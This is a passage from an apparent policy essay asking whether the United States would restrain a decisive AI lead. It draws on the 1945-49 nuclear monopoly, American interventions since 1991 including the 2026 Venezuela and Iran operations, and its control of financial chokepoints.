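Most of these safeguards make misuse harder but not impossible. A government can rewrite a model's instructions, and officials with a good record can change their minds or leave. The congressional measures would do more, but they depend on Congress being willing to use the powers it gets.

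The more speculative proposals are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and triggers that would automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, because UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A first-strike trigger would be much riskier, since an adversary might fake the signal that activates it. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such mechanisms today, and they are not sure it should.

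### When restraint pays

The same problem can be put as a small calculation, which again uses invented numbers and does not come from Patell and Guest. Suppose that exploiting other countries would bring the dominant state a single gain, G. Cooperation with them is worth V a year to it, and if it exploits them they can withhold a share p of that benefit every year from then on. The discount factor d says how much the state values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. Adding up all the future years gives a multiplier of d/(1 − d). Restraint pays if

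p × V × d/(1 − d) ≥ G.

Suppose G is 50, V is 10 and d is 0.9, which makes the multiplier 9. If the others can withhold everything, p is 1 and the dominant state would lose 90 by exploiting them. That is more than the 50 it would gain, so it does better to hold back. If they can withhold only 30%, a dominant state with the same character would lose 27 and come out ahead by 23. The gain and the loss are equal when p is about 0.56.

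Impatience also reduces the long-term loss from exploiting others. If the discount factor d is 0.8, as it may be for a leader who thinks mainly about the next election, the multiplier falls to 4, and the exploiter loses at most 40 even if the others withhold everything.

A large AI lead would probably lower p. Other countries punish the United States mainly by refusing to trade, lend, share intelligence or host its bases. If AI let Americans design and make at home much of what they now buy abroad, such refusals would hurt less. Countries that depended on American AI would also hesitate to refuse. And p depends on these countries acting together, but a hegemon could keep many of them apart if it could offer each a private deal.

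But p would not fall to zero quickly. *AI and Grand Strategy*, a January 2026 essay by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that the United States cannot easily replace the chipmaking expertise of firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of its rare earths. As long as American AI depends on these suppliers, other countries can withhold materials and expertise it needs.

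Policy could keep p high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what might follow if AI greatly accelerated research, recommends spreading data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. The dangers it lists include takeover by the humans who control superintelligent AI, as well as by AI itself.

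The calculation assumes that the dominant state cares only about its own gains. A government with real goodwill would get less satisfaction from exploiting others, so its G would be smaller and it might hold back even at a low p. This is the best reply to the structural argument, but restraint that depends on goodwill is also the most vulnerable to a change of aims, because a new government can have a much larger G while p stays low.

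### Could any lead be that large?

Patell and Guest are more hopeful once they drop the assumption that everyone knows what is coming. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would want to use one to trample others. The adversary may also expect to catch up later, so the promise would only have to last until then. Under these conditions, modest measures could reassure it enough to prevent a war.

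This is a sensible conclusion about preventing war, but it is less reassuring about how the United States would behave, because an adversary's uncertainty does not restrain Washington. Other states would need a promise of restraint only if the American advantage were real, which is when reassuring them would be hardest.

But the advantage may never be real. Fearon makes this case in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

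An attacker trying to disarm a well-prepared nuclear state would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. The defender could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or move its submarines into an inland lake. A perfect missile shield would be no easier to build, and it would not stop a bomb smuggled in by boat. Amodei worries that AI might locate the submarines, but Fearon argues that the attacker would need near certainty about everything else too.

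North Korea shows how much protection a few nuclear weapons can give. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and the United States has not managed to coerce it into giving them up. Fearon concludes that even enormous AI-driven growth would not give a country much ability to conquer a nuclear-armed one.

He also replies to people who insist that superintelligent AI could overcome every such obstacle. If AI gave its owners godlike powers, he argues, it would make little sense to race for them, because no system of accountability could be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

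Fearon's argument is persuasive about China and Russia, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The other 184 members of the United Nations have no nuclear deterrent of their own, and many American allies rely on American warheads. Fearon himself expects AI to make armies more effective against non-nuclear opponents. Nuclear weapons also do little to deter lesser kinds of pressure, since few governments would threaten nuclear war over a trade dispute or a canceled AI contract. The United States could therefore fall short of a decisive strategic advantage and still be a hegemon that most of the world could not resist.

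The danger of unbalanced power also depends on how fast AI progresses. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one country impose absolute hegemony. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. He also wants the United States to use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that others do not expect it to subjugate them. He admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and puts the most emphasis on making societies and AI infrastructure harder to damage.

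Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, share the emphasis on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They argue that the United States should prepare to get through the transition safely whatever course it takes, instead of relying entirely on reaching AGI first. Lonergan and Jensen use "restraint" in yet another sense, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy at home. They do not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, so they see less need for primacy.

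Any of these policies might make the United States less inclined to dominate, but a later government could drop them. The RAND essays are mainly about stability between great powers. Lonergan and Jensen's policy could leave poorer countries with less American protection as well as less intervention.

If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, other countries will keep some bargaining power for a while, and the United States will have time to accept firmer limits before its lead becomes overwhelming. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to dramatically accelerate research.

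## What did the United States do with its nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945, when it dropped two on Japan, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This monopoly is the closest precedent for a country getting far ahead in AI. During those four years, when no other country could retaliate with atomic bombs, American leaders had to decide whether to use the bomb again and whether to share control of it.

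### A small and unready arsenal

The monopoly was weaker than it looked. Published counts of the stockpile differ. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives the official figures. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of American historical statistics, gives higher ones.

| Year | Official count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
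| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Part of the gap may come from counting on different dates. The historian David Alan Rosenberg gave the official numbers for mid-1946, mid-1947 and mid-1948 in "The Origins of Overkill" (1983). He also found that none of these bombs was ready to use, since 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Through 1948, only about 30 bombers, all based in New Mexico, could carry the bombs.

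In 1947 the armed forces did not have enough trained teams to assemble even the few bombs they had. Military planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. When President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile, he "looked grim and gray", according to a witness quoted in *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002).

### The offer to give up the bomb

In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world could control atomic energy. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the thinking. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, released in March, concluded that inspections alone could not keep countries from building bombs, because the early steps in making reactor fuel and bomb material are the same.

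The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread these plants among countries so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its knowledge, its factories and finally its bombs in stages.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations that June. Baruch made three main changes, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe as more hawkish and friendlier to business:

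- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block that punishment.
- Private companies would keep most of the mining and refining.

Baruch changed less about the timing of disarmament. Both versions of the plan began with a survey of raw materials and left the American bombs until late in the process, without setting a date. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, found that the United States never went beyond a pledge to dispose of its bombs once effective safeguards existed. Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

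The Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come before controls. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty under which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months and controls would be settled separately. The United States would not consider the proposal.

Moscow had reasons to refuse Baruch's plan even if it was negotiating in good faith. Inspectors would find its atomic plants, which American bombers could then attack. The United States and its friends had a majority at the United Nations, so without a veto the Soviet Union could not block their decisions. Henry Wallace, Truman's own secretary of commerce, pointed out that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

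But Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any version of the plan would have persuaded him to stop. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The UN commission approved a report based largely on the American plan in December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never put into effect.

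The plan is therefore poor evidence that the United States was unwilling to share control, since the Soviet Union would probably have refused better terms. It is also weak evidence of willingness, because a government might have insisted on keeping its bombs until the end whether it sincerely wanted international control or only wanted to look generous while keeping its monopoly. Some American officials had the first motive and others had the second. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda by the middle of 1946. The United States was also secretly trying to corner the world's supply of high-grade uranium.

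### Cutting off Britain

Britain is a cleaner test because it was a democracy and an ally, and its scientists had helped build the bomb through the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program. In the secret Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised to cooperate on atomic energy and not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. A year later they agreed to continue full collaboration after the war.

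Truman told the British in April 1946 that their agreement on atomic cooperation covered only basic science, not help with building plants. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. It forbade the exchange of information even on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. As Wu notes, the act made it illegal to honor the wartime agreements as Britain understood them.

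Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when it passed the act, and McMahon later told Churchill that Congress would have acted differently if it had known. That makes the episode look more like a failure of secret government than a deliberate betrayal. But when congressional leaders found out in 1947, Congress did not restore the partnership. Senators were alarmed that Britain had a say over the American bomb, and they wanted to end this before they voted on Marshall Plan aid. In January 1948, Britain gave up its right of consent in return for a limited exchange of information.

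This right was the only formal check another country had on American use of the bomb. The United States had accepted it during the war and got rid of it when Britain was too poor to insist on keeping it. Britain had already decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

### Pressure without use

Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that the United States used the bomb as a diplomatic weapon from the start. In his account, Truman put off confronting Stalin over Eastern Europe until the bomb was ready, then used it on Japan, which was already close to surrender, largely to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with.

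Most historians think this goes too far. Barton Bernstein replied that American leaders had long assumed they would use the bomb to end the war, and saw its effect on Moscow as a bonus. Robert Maddox accused Alperovitz of quoting documents out of context. But Bernstein conceded that Truman's advisers hoped to gain from Soviet fear, and Byrnes certainly did.

Byrnes was soon disappointed. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe say that Byrnes came to support international control after he realized the bomb was not helping him in negotiations.

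The United States made its most open attempt at nuclear pressure after the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. Truman rejected the idea of forcing a way through by land and supplied the city by air. In July he also sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. These planes could not carry atomic bombs, and no atomic bombs went with them, but a B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, and newspapers assumed that these were atomic bombers too. Stalin kept up the blockade for another ten months but did not shoot down the transport planes, perhaps partly because he feared the bomb.

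The bomb was poorly suited to this kind of bargaining because nobody believed the United States would destroy Moscow over the government of Romania. A country leading in AI could make smaller and more believable threats, such as slowing another country's access to its models, so the failure of atomic diplomacy is little reason to expect AI diplomacy to fail.

### Who controlled the weapons

The McMahon Act gave custody of the bombs to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, the military asked Truman to transfer them to the armed forces, and he refused. According to Lilienthal, who by then headed the commission, Truman said the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

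That September Truman approved NSC-30, a National Security Council paper on atomic warfare. It told the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons and to plan accordingly, but left the decision to the president. It also advised against deciding in advance whether the United States would use them in a future war. The policy stopped generals from starting an atomic war but put no limit on the president. Truman told his defense officials that he prayed he would never have to give the order, but that he would give it if necessary.

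The war plans came to depend on Truman's permission to use atomic weapons. Halfmoon, a plan of May 1948, called for dropping 50 bombs on 20 Soviet cities. Truman disliked it and asked for an alternative without atomic weapons, but Defense Secretary James Forrestal stopped work on the alternative that summer. By the end of the year, a new plan called for 133 bombs on 70 cities. Truman personally hated the bomb, but his small budgets for conventional forces left the military less and less able to fight a major war without it.

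### The case for striking first

Some people wanted to use the monopoly against the Soviet Union before it ended. Zaidi and Dafoe name the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known for his pacifism, called for threatening war as part of a plan for world peace.

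They reasoned that war would come anyway and would be far worse once both sides had bombs. This resembles the comparative argument for American AI dominance, in which one country must act now because the alternative is a disaster for everyone. Most people who defend the AI argument do not propose a war, but the example shows how much violence people can justify when they think the alternatives are that bad.

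Some in the armed forces supported striking first, but they were often cryptic about it because it offended a strong American ideal, as the military historian Gentile explains. The idea never became policy. In August 1950, when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to secure peace, the administration disowned him.

### Why no attack came

The shortage of bombs is a large part of the explanation. With 13 or even 50 bombs, few suitable aircraft and poor intelligence about where the Soviet atomic plants were, the United States could not be confident of stopping the Soviet program. This explanation is weaker for 1949, when there were 170 bombs, and it would apply poorly to AI. Once a company has trained a model, it does not have to build each copy by hand and can run as many as its computers allow, though a country with a commanding lead might be short of computing power for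 a while.

An attack would also have started a war in Europe. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions after demobilization, while the Western powers had fewer than 800,000 soldiers on the continent. American planners expected Soviet forces to overrun Western Europe. The Harmon report, an official review from May 1949, found that bombing 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people without preventing the invasion. The danger to its allies therefore gave the United States a reason not to attack. China and Russia could similarly deter an AI-armed United States if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, but most countries could not.

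Moral revulsion mattered too, at least to Truman. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval and told his cabinet that he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people. In *The Cold War* (2005), the historian John Lewis Gaddis credits Truman with breaking a very old human habit of using whatever weapons people invent.

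But one man's horror is different from a rule that others expect him to follow. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) traces how a rule against using nuclear weapons developed over the following decades, helped by public protest. It hardly existed in the 1940s. In a *Fortune* poll in late 1945, nearly a quarter of Americans said the country should have dropped many more bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender. The revulsion also came from seeing what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A country could use an AI lead to spy, manipulate elections or put pressure on an economy without causing such visible destruction, so there may be no similar shock to start a taboo.

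Democratic politics also restrained Truman. Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home, and nearly seven million had left the army by April 1946. A president who started another war would have had to draft many of them again. This restraint depends on governments needing millions of willing citizens to fight, and AI may reduce that need. The public was not reliably peaceful either, since support for a preventive war grew after 1950.

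Voters also knew little about the bomb itself. They could oppose a war in general without being able to judge plans that the government kept secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which McMahon, who wrote the law on atomic energy, complained that he did not know whether the country had five bombs or five hundred.

Finally, American officials did not know how soon their monopoly would end. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Many officials were so confident that they opposed a program to detect Soviet tests. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better information about Soviet progress could have strengthened the case for a strike.

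Marc Trachtenberg's "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988) supports that suspicion. He studied the years just after the monopoly, when officials could see the American advantage shrinking, and found much more interest in forcing a showdown than earlier historians had recognized. American policy became bolder as rearmament took effect. If he is right, some of the earlier caution came from complacency and weakness.

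This complicates Ikenberry's argument that a leading state expecting to decline has reason to accept limits. Such a state also has reason to attack while it still has the advantage, and a government that feared losing its lead in AI would feel the same pressure.

### Not attacking and not sharing control

The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to start a war, even when generals and respected intellectuals gave it reasons to. Shortages and fear for Europe are probably enough to explain why it launched no preventive war. They do not explain why Truman kept the bombs away from the military during the Berlin crisis or asked for a war plan that did not use them, so those choices should count as real restraint. But they were one president's choices, and we cannot tell from this record what another president would have done if victory had been easy and nearly certain, as it might be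 with a decisive lead in AI.

The United States did much worse at sharing control. Soviet hostility excuses much of what happened to the Baruch Plan, but it does not explain why Britain lost access to the knowledge it had helped create and its say over the weapon. Britain had relied on a president's secret promise, which Congress had never approved. Amodei's coalition would ask democracies to trust American technology in a similar way. They would be wise to get the coalition's terms written into American law while they still have something to bargain with.

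## How has the United States used its military predominance since 1991?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the United States again had no military equal, and this time it had enough aircraft, ships and foreign bases to use its advantage almost anywhere. In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth called this situation unprecedented in the modern era. The decades since are the longest test so far of how the country behaves without a military equal.

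### Counting interventions

The fullest count comes from the Military Intervention Project at Tufts University, whose data the political scientists Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft introduced in 2022. The project counts threats and displays of force and covert operations as interventions, as well as fighting. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reported that the project found 392 American interventions between 1776 and 2019, more than a quarter of them since the end of the Cold War. The Russian business daily RBC's *How Often the United States Has Conducted Military Operations and How Effective They Were* gives 114 for the post-Cold War years. That is nearly four a year, compared with about two a year during the Cold War.

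Earlier interventions could explain part of this rise, since one often leads to another. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) still found a significant increase after 1990 in a statistical model that controlled for earlier interventions and other likely causes. It concludes that unipolarity may push the dominant state into more armed disputes without necessarily increasing them worldwide.

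The total can count a warship sent to a foreign coast the same as the invasion of Iraq, and in 52% of the cases the United States went no further than displaying force. Totals also depend heavily on definitions. The Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Intervention Project (MIP)* describes an early version of the data that had more than 500 interventions, over a third of them after 1999. The later version has only 72 after 2000, or 18% of its total. No such count includes the occasions when the United States could have used force but chose not to.

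Who started the disputes may matter more than how many there were. Toft and Kushi (2023), in *The Roots of Washington's Addiction to Military Force*, report that the share begun by America's adversaries fell steeply after the Cold War, especially after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The United States used force more often over this period even though its adversaries provoked it less.

### Counting the dead

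*How Death Outlives War* (Savell, 2023), from Brown University's Costs of War project, estimated that 4.5 to 4.7 million people had died in the post-9/11 war zones of Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. According to a press release carried by Common Dreams, 906,000 to 937,000 of them died directly from the violence. The rest died of hunger, disease and other effects of ruined economies and health services. The project compiles its count of direct deaths from reported deaths, and Crawford and Lutz (2021), in *Human Cost of Post-9/11 Wars*, call the results approximations.

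Nobody counted these indirect deaths one by one. The estimate multiplies direct deaths by four, an average that the Geneva Declaration Secretariat (2008) proposed after finding between 3 and 15 indirect deaths for each direct one in most recent conflicts with good data. Yemen may fall below that range. The Jordan Times' *As Asian, African powers offer mediation in Ukraine war* cites a United Nations estimate of 377,000 deaths there, 60% of them from lack of health care, food and water, which works out at 1.5 indirect deaths for each direct one. Applying these ratios to the same direct deaths gives very different totals:

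| Indirect deaths per direct death | Total deaths |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (Yemen) | 2.3 million |
| 3 (bottom of the range) | 3.6–3.7 million |
| 4 (the average used) | 4.5–4.7 million |
| 15 (top of the range) | 14.5–15 million |

Savell does not say how many of these deaths the United States caused. Her total includes people who died because of the Syrian government, the Taliban and the US-backed, Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. Syria would probably have had a civil war anyway.

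American responsibility is clearest in Iraq, where the United States chose to start the war, but even there estimates of the death toll conflict. One survey estimated 151,000 violent deaths between 2003 and 2006 and another estimated about 600,000, though even the lower figure is an enormous loss of life.

### Kuwait, Kosovo, Iraq and Libya

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush went to war to reverse Iraq's conquest of Kuwait. The UN Security Council had authorized "all necessary means", with Soviet support, and Congress had voted in favor. Allies paid most of the cost. After 100 hours of ground fighting, the Iraqi army was out of Kuwait and Bush halted the offensive. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, explained in *A World Transformed* (1998) that going on to Baghdad would have exceeded the UN mandate, split the coalition and left Americans occupying a hostile country.

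President George H. W. Bush's decision not to take Baghdad in 1991 is the best example of American self-limitation since the Cold War, because Iraq's army could not have saved the city. But this restraint did not help the Iraqis whom Bush had encouraged to overthrow Saddam Hussein. When they tried, Saddam's forces killed tens of thousands of them. American, British and French forces later protected the Kurds in the north.

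Kosovo is almost the reverse case. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling Kosovo's Albanians. Russia would have vetoed a UN authorization, so NATO justified the war by citing the humanitarian emergency and earlier UN resolutions, which had not authorized force. An independent international commission later called the war "illegal but legitimate". NATO allies did restrain Washington by blocking some targets, and President Clinton ruled out a ground invasion early on because he feared American casualties. More than 800,000 Albanians had fled or been driven out of Kosovo, and most went home within months. The United States probably did good by ignoring a legal limit, as Britain had done off the coast of Brazil.

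The second President Bush used the same freedom to invade Iraq in 2003. Congress had authorized him to use force, but he and the British government gave up on a new UN resolution when they could not get the votes. They argued that Iraq's failure to disarm had revived the UN's 1990 authorization. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish territory, so the troops invaded from Kuwait.

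Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction. Toft (2026) argues in *Could Venezuela be another Iraq or Afghanistan* that Bush made the occupation worse by choosing the Defense Department's plan over the State Department's. The Defense Department assumed that the threat of force, with help from private contractors, would be enough for a quick transition to democracy. Instead, the United States became responsible for electricity, water and jobs, and Iraqis blamed it when it failed to provide them.

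Insurgents and American voters eventually restrained the United States in Iraq, which the Security Council had been unable to do. American forces left in 2011, after Iraq's government refused to give them immunity from its courts. The United States had not annexed any of Iraq or kept its oil. It also accepted a refusal from a government it had helped create, which many earlier empires would not have done.

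In Libya in 2011, the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army but ruled out an occupation. Russia and China abstained. NATO kept bombing until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi, and a British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the mission to protect civilians had drifted into regime change. President Obama sent no ground army and left much of the bombing to allies. This kept American losses very low, but it also made it easier for the United States to disengage during the civil war and militia rule that followed. Gaddafi had given up his nuclear program in 2003 in return for better relations with the United States and Britain, and other governments could see that this had not protected him under a later American president.

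The United States made a legal argument for each of the four wars, but the 1991 war is the only one in which the limits of the authorization clearly helped decide where the fighting stopped. *Why seek international organisation approval under unipolarity*, which draws on interviews with senior American policymakers, finds that American leaders seek UN or NATO approval mainly for narrower reasons, such as satisfying Congress, rather than out of fear that other countries will retaliate on other issues.

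### Venezuela, Iran and the threats of 2026

Smaller operations had become routine by the 2020s. Savell found in *United States Counterterrorism Operations Under the Biden Administration, 2021-2023* that the United States conducted counterterrorism operations in 78 countries in those three years, down from 85 in the previous three. The operations included air strikes in at least four countries and ground combat in at least nine.

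On January 3, 2026, American troops flew into Caracas at night, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, and took them to New York. Dartmouth's *Strength Over Peace* (2026) notes that President Trump had promised to be a "president of peace". The White House cited the president's constitutional power to defend the country, according to The Week's *A running list of the countries where Trump has authorized military action* (2026). The Center for International Policy's *Illegality without Consequences* argues that the operation was not self-defense, because drug trafficking is not an armed attack.

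Maduro was a dictator who had helped ruin his country, so removing him might have left Venezuelans better off. But Trump announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela until a transition, and Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Trump warned that she would fare worse than Maduro if she did not do "what's right". That threat gives her more reason to please Washington than to please Venezuelans.

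Success in Caracas may have made the next war more likely. In January, Middle East Eye (2026) quoted Will Smith, an expert on American strategy, as saying that the quick victory and the lack of protest at home had left Trump "emboldened". In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, hitting more than 1,000 targets and killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American bombers had already struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

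The result was a long stalemate. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes a ceasefire in April and an agreement in June that soon collapsed. At the start of December, the American navy was blockading Iranian ports and escorting tankers through the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. A European official quoted in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) said that the campaign had strengthened Iran's hardliners and worsened the nuclear problem. An American official replied that economic pressure was devastating Iran and made major combat unnecessary.

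Trump held off on more bombing because he had come to believe that it would not change the outcome and that Iran might attack energy plants in the Gulf. American military planners also worried about their forces' readiness and about a less friendly Congress, where Democrats will take control in January 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Al Bayan's *Trump Toward a Lasting Deal with Iran*, though an American military official disputed that account. But in late November Trump said he was leaning toward another large campaign in 2027 unless Iran made a deal, as Arutz Sheva's *Iranian Parliament Speaker* reports.

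In January 2026, Trump also put pressure on Cuba and on Denmark, a NATO ally. After the Caracas raid deprived Cuba of Venezuelan oil, he threatened tariffs on any country that supplied the island instead. The White House refused to rule out force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and Trump threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with tariffs over the issue. After European governments resisted and financial markets fell, he dropped the tariff threat and said he would not use force.

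### The case for American primacy

Defenders of American predominance think its main achievement is the wars it prevented, which a list of interventions leaves out. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *America Abroad* (2016) that American alliances deter attacks on allies and reassure those allies enough that they do not start arms races or build nuclear weapons. Robert Kagan argues more broadly in *The World America Made* (2012) that peace among the great powers, open trade and the spread of democracy all depend on American power and would not survive long without it.

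Those who see American predominance as benevolent and self-limiting have good evidence. The great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War. The United States has annexed no country since 1991, and its navy has protected all countries' shipping, including its competitors'. NATO has grown from 16 members at the end of the Cold War to 32, because governments asked to join. Allies can also refuse American requests. The Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty on American bases in 1991, and American forces left the next year. The Soviet Union, by contrast, sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 when they tried to act independently.

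Brooks and Wohlforth also distinguish this system of alliances from wars to remake other countries. They consider the invasion of Iraq a mistake that the United States could have avoided while keeping all its alliances. That is a fair point about strategy, but the same forces and bases serve both purposes. A country that keeps them to protect its allies has to be trusted not to use them for another Iraq.

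The events of 2026 weaken parts of the defense of US predominance. The United States helped start a war that disrupted one of the world's most important sea lanes, and then had to escort ships through that lane. Its threats over Greenland made Denmark worry about losing territory to an ally that protects it.

### The case against it

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, argues in *Restraint* (2014) that primacy is expensive and often self-defeating. Some allies spend too little on their own defense, and others take risks because they expect the United States to rescue them. Foreign occupation also provokes nationalism, which makes even a weak country hard to control. Posen would give up many commitments but keep a strong navy to protect the sea lanes.

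In *The Great Delusion* (2018), John Mearsheimer argues that a liberal state with no rival to fear is free to try to make other countries liberal too. He says that its belief that everyone has the same rights gives it reasons to intervene all over the world, and that it ends up fighting wars that harm the people it meant to help. If he is right, American ideals can't be relied on to prevent the misuse of American power.

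Nuno Monteiro argued that a dominant state will keep fighting weak states that defy it, and his argument fits the record well. He noted in *Unrest Assured* that the United States had been at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. It has since fought Venezuela and Iran, neither of which had a great power willing to fight for it.

### The missing comparison

To know whether this record was benevolent, we would have to compare it with the same decades without American predominance, which nobody can observe. For example, peace among the great powers began during the Cold War, when there were two superpowers, and nuclear weapons may explain much of it. If they do, Kagan credits American primacy with something that would have happened anyway. But if American alliances prevented a war between, say, Japan and China, that would be their greatest success, and no dataset would record it.

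The critics have a similar difficulty. The rise in interventions after 1990 coincided with new civil wars and new weapons, and later with the September 11 attacks, so unipolarity may not be the only cause. Toft and Kushi acknowledge that if the United States had pulled back, it would have had to stand by during mass killings. It did stand by in Rwanda in 1994, when extremists murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days.

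Individual wars are easier to judge than the whole era. Without American power, Iraq would probably have kept Kuwait, and many Kosovo Albanians might never have returned home. Without the American invasion in 2003, Iraqis would have remained under a cruel dictator, but fewer would very likely have died in the next few years. The United States was about equally dominant in all three cases. Its power made each war possible, but whether the war helped depended heavily on its leaders' aims and judgment.

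Toft and Kushi expected China's rise to make the United States more cautious, because any intervention might lead to a confrontation with another superpower. China has continued to rise, but the United States has still attacked Venezuela and Iran. Two wars under one president are not enough to refute this theory, but they suggest that a change of president can matter more than a change in the balance of power.

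A larger military advantage would not necessarily lead the United States to conquer territory. It could have taken territory since 1991 but took none, and the prospect of military and economic losses probably does not fully explain why. But such losses, or the fear of them, did the most to limit its wars once they had begun. Clinton feared casualties in Kosovo, insurgents wore down the occupation of Iraq, and Iran could threaten the Gulf's energy supplies. Drones and cyberattacks run by AI could reduce American casualties, and better intelligence could help the United States find a weaker country's missiles and mines before that country used them. A government in Iran's position would then be much less able to deter a second campaign.

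## How has the United States used the financial and technological chokepoints it controls?

The United States put economic pressure on Iran for decades before it bombed the country. Few Americans die from using this kind of pressure, so the fear of casualties does little to restrain it. Much of it depends on chokepoints, which are points in a financial or technological network that most users must pass through and that one state can close. The United States controls more of them than any other country. In June 2026, it used one to cut foreigners off from two of the most capable AI models.

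### How a network becomes a weapon

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why globalization has often concentrated power. Many scholars had expected it to spread power instead, because countries that trade with one another are all vulnerable.

Their explanation starts with how networks grow. A bank that wants to send payments abroad will join the system that most other banks already use, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank. Leaving puts a bank at a disadvantage unless many others leave at the same time. SWIFT, a messaging service near Brussels that banks use to arrange international payments, served about 500 firms in 22 countries when it began in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories.

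Each of these hubs is on some country's territory, and many ended up in the United States because American companies led the market while the networks were growing. Nobody designed the hubs as weapons, but a state with legal authority over one can watch its traffic. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could see every inmate. The state can also cut users off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

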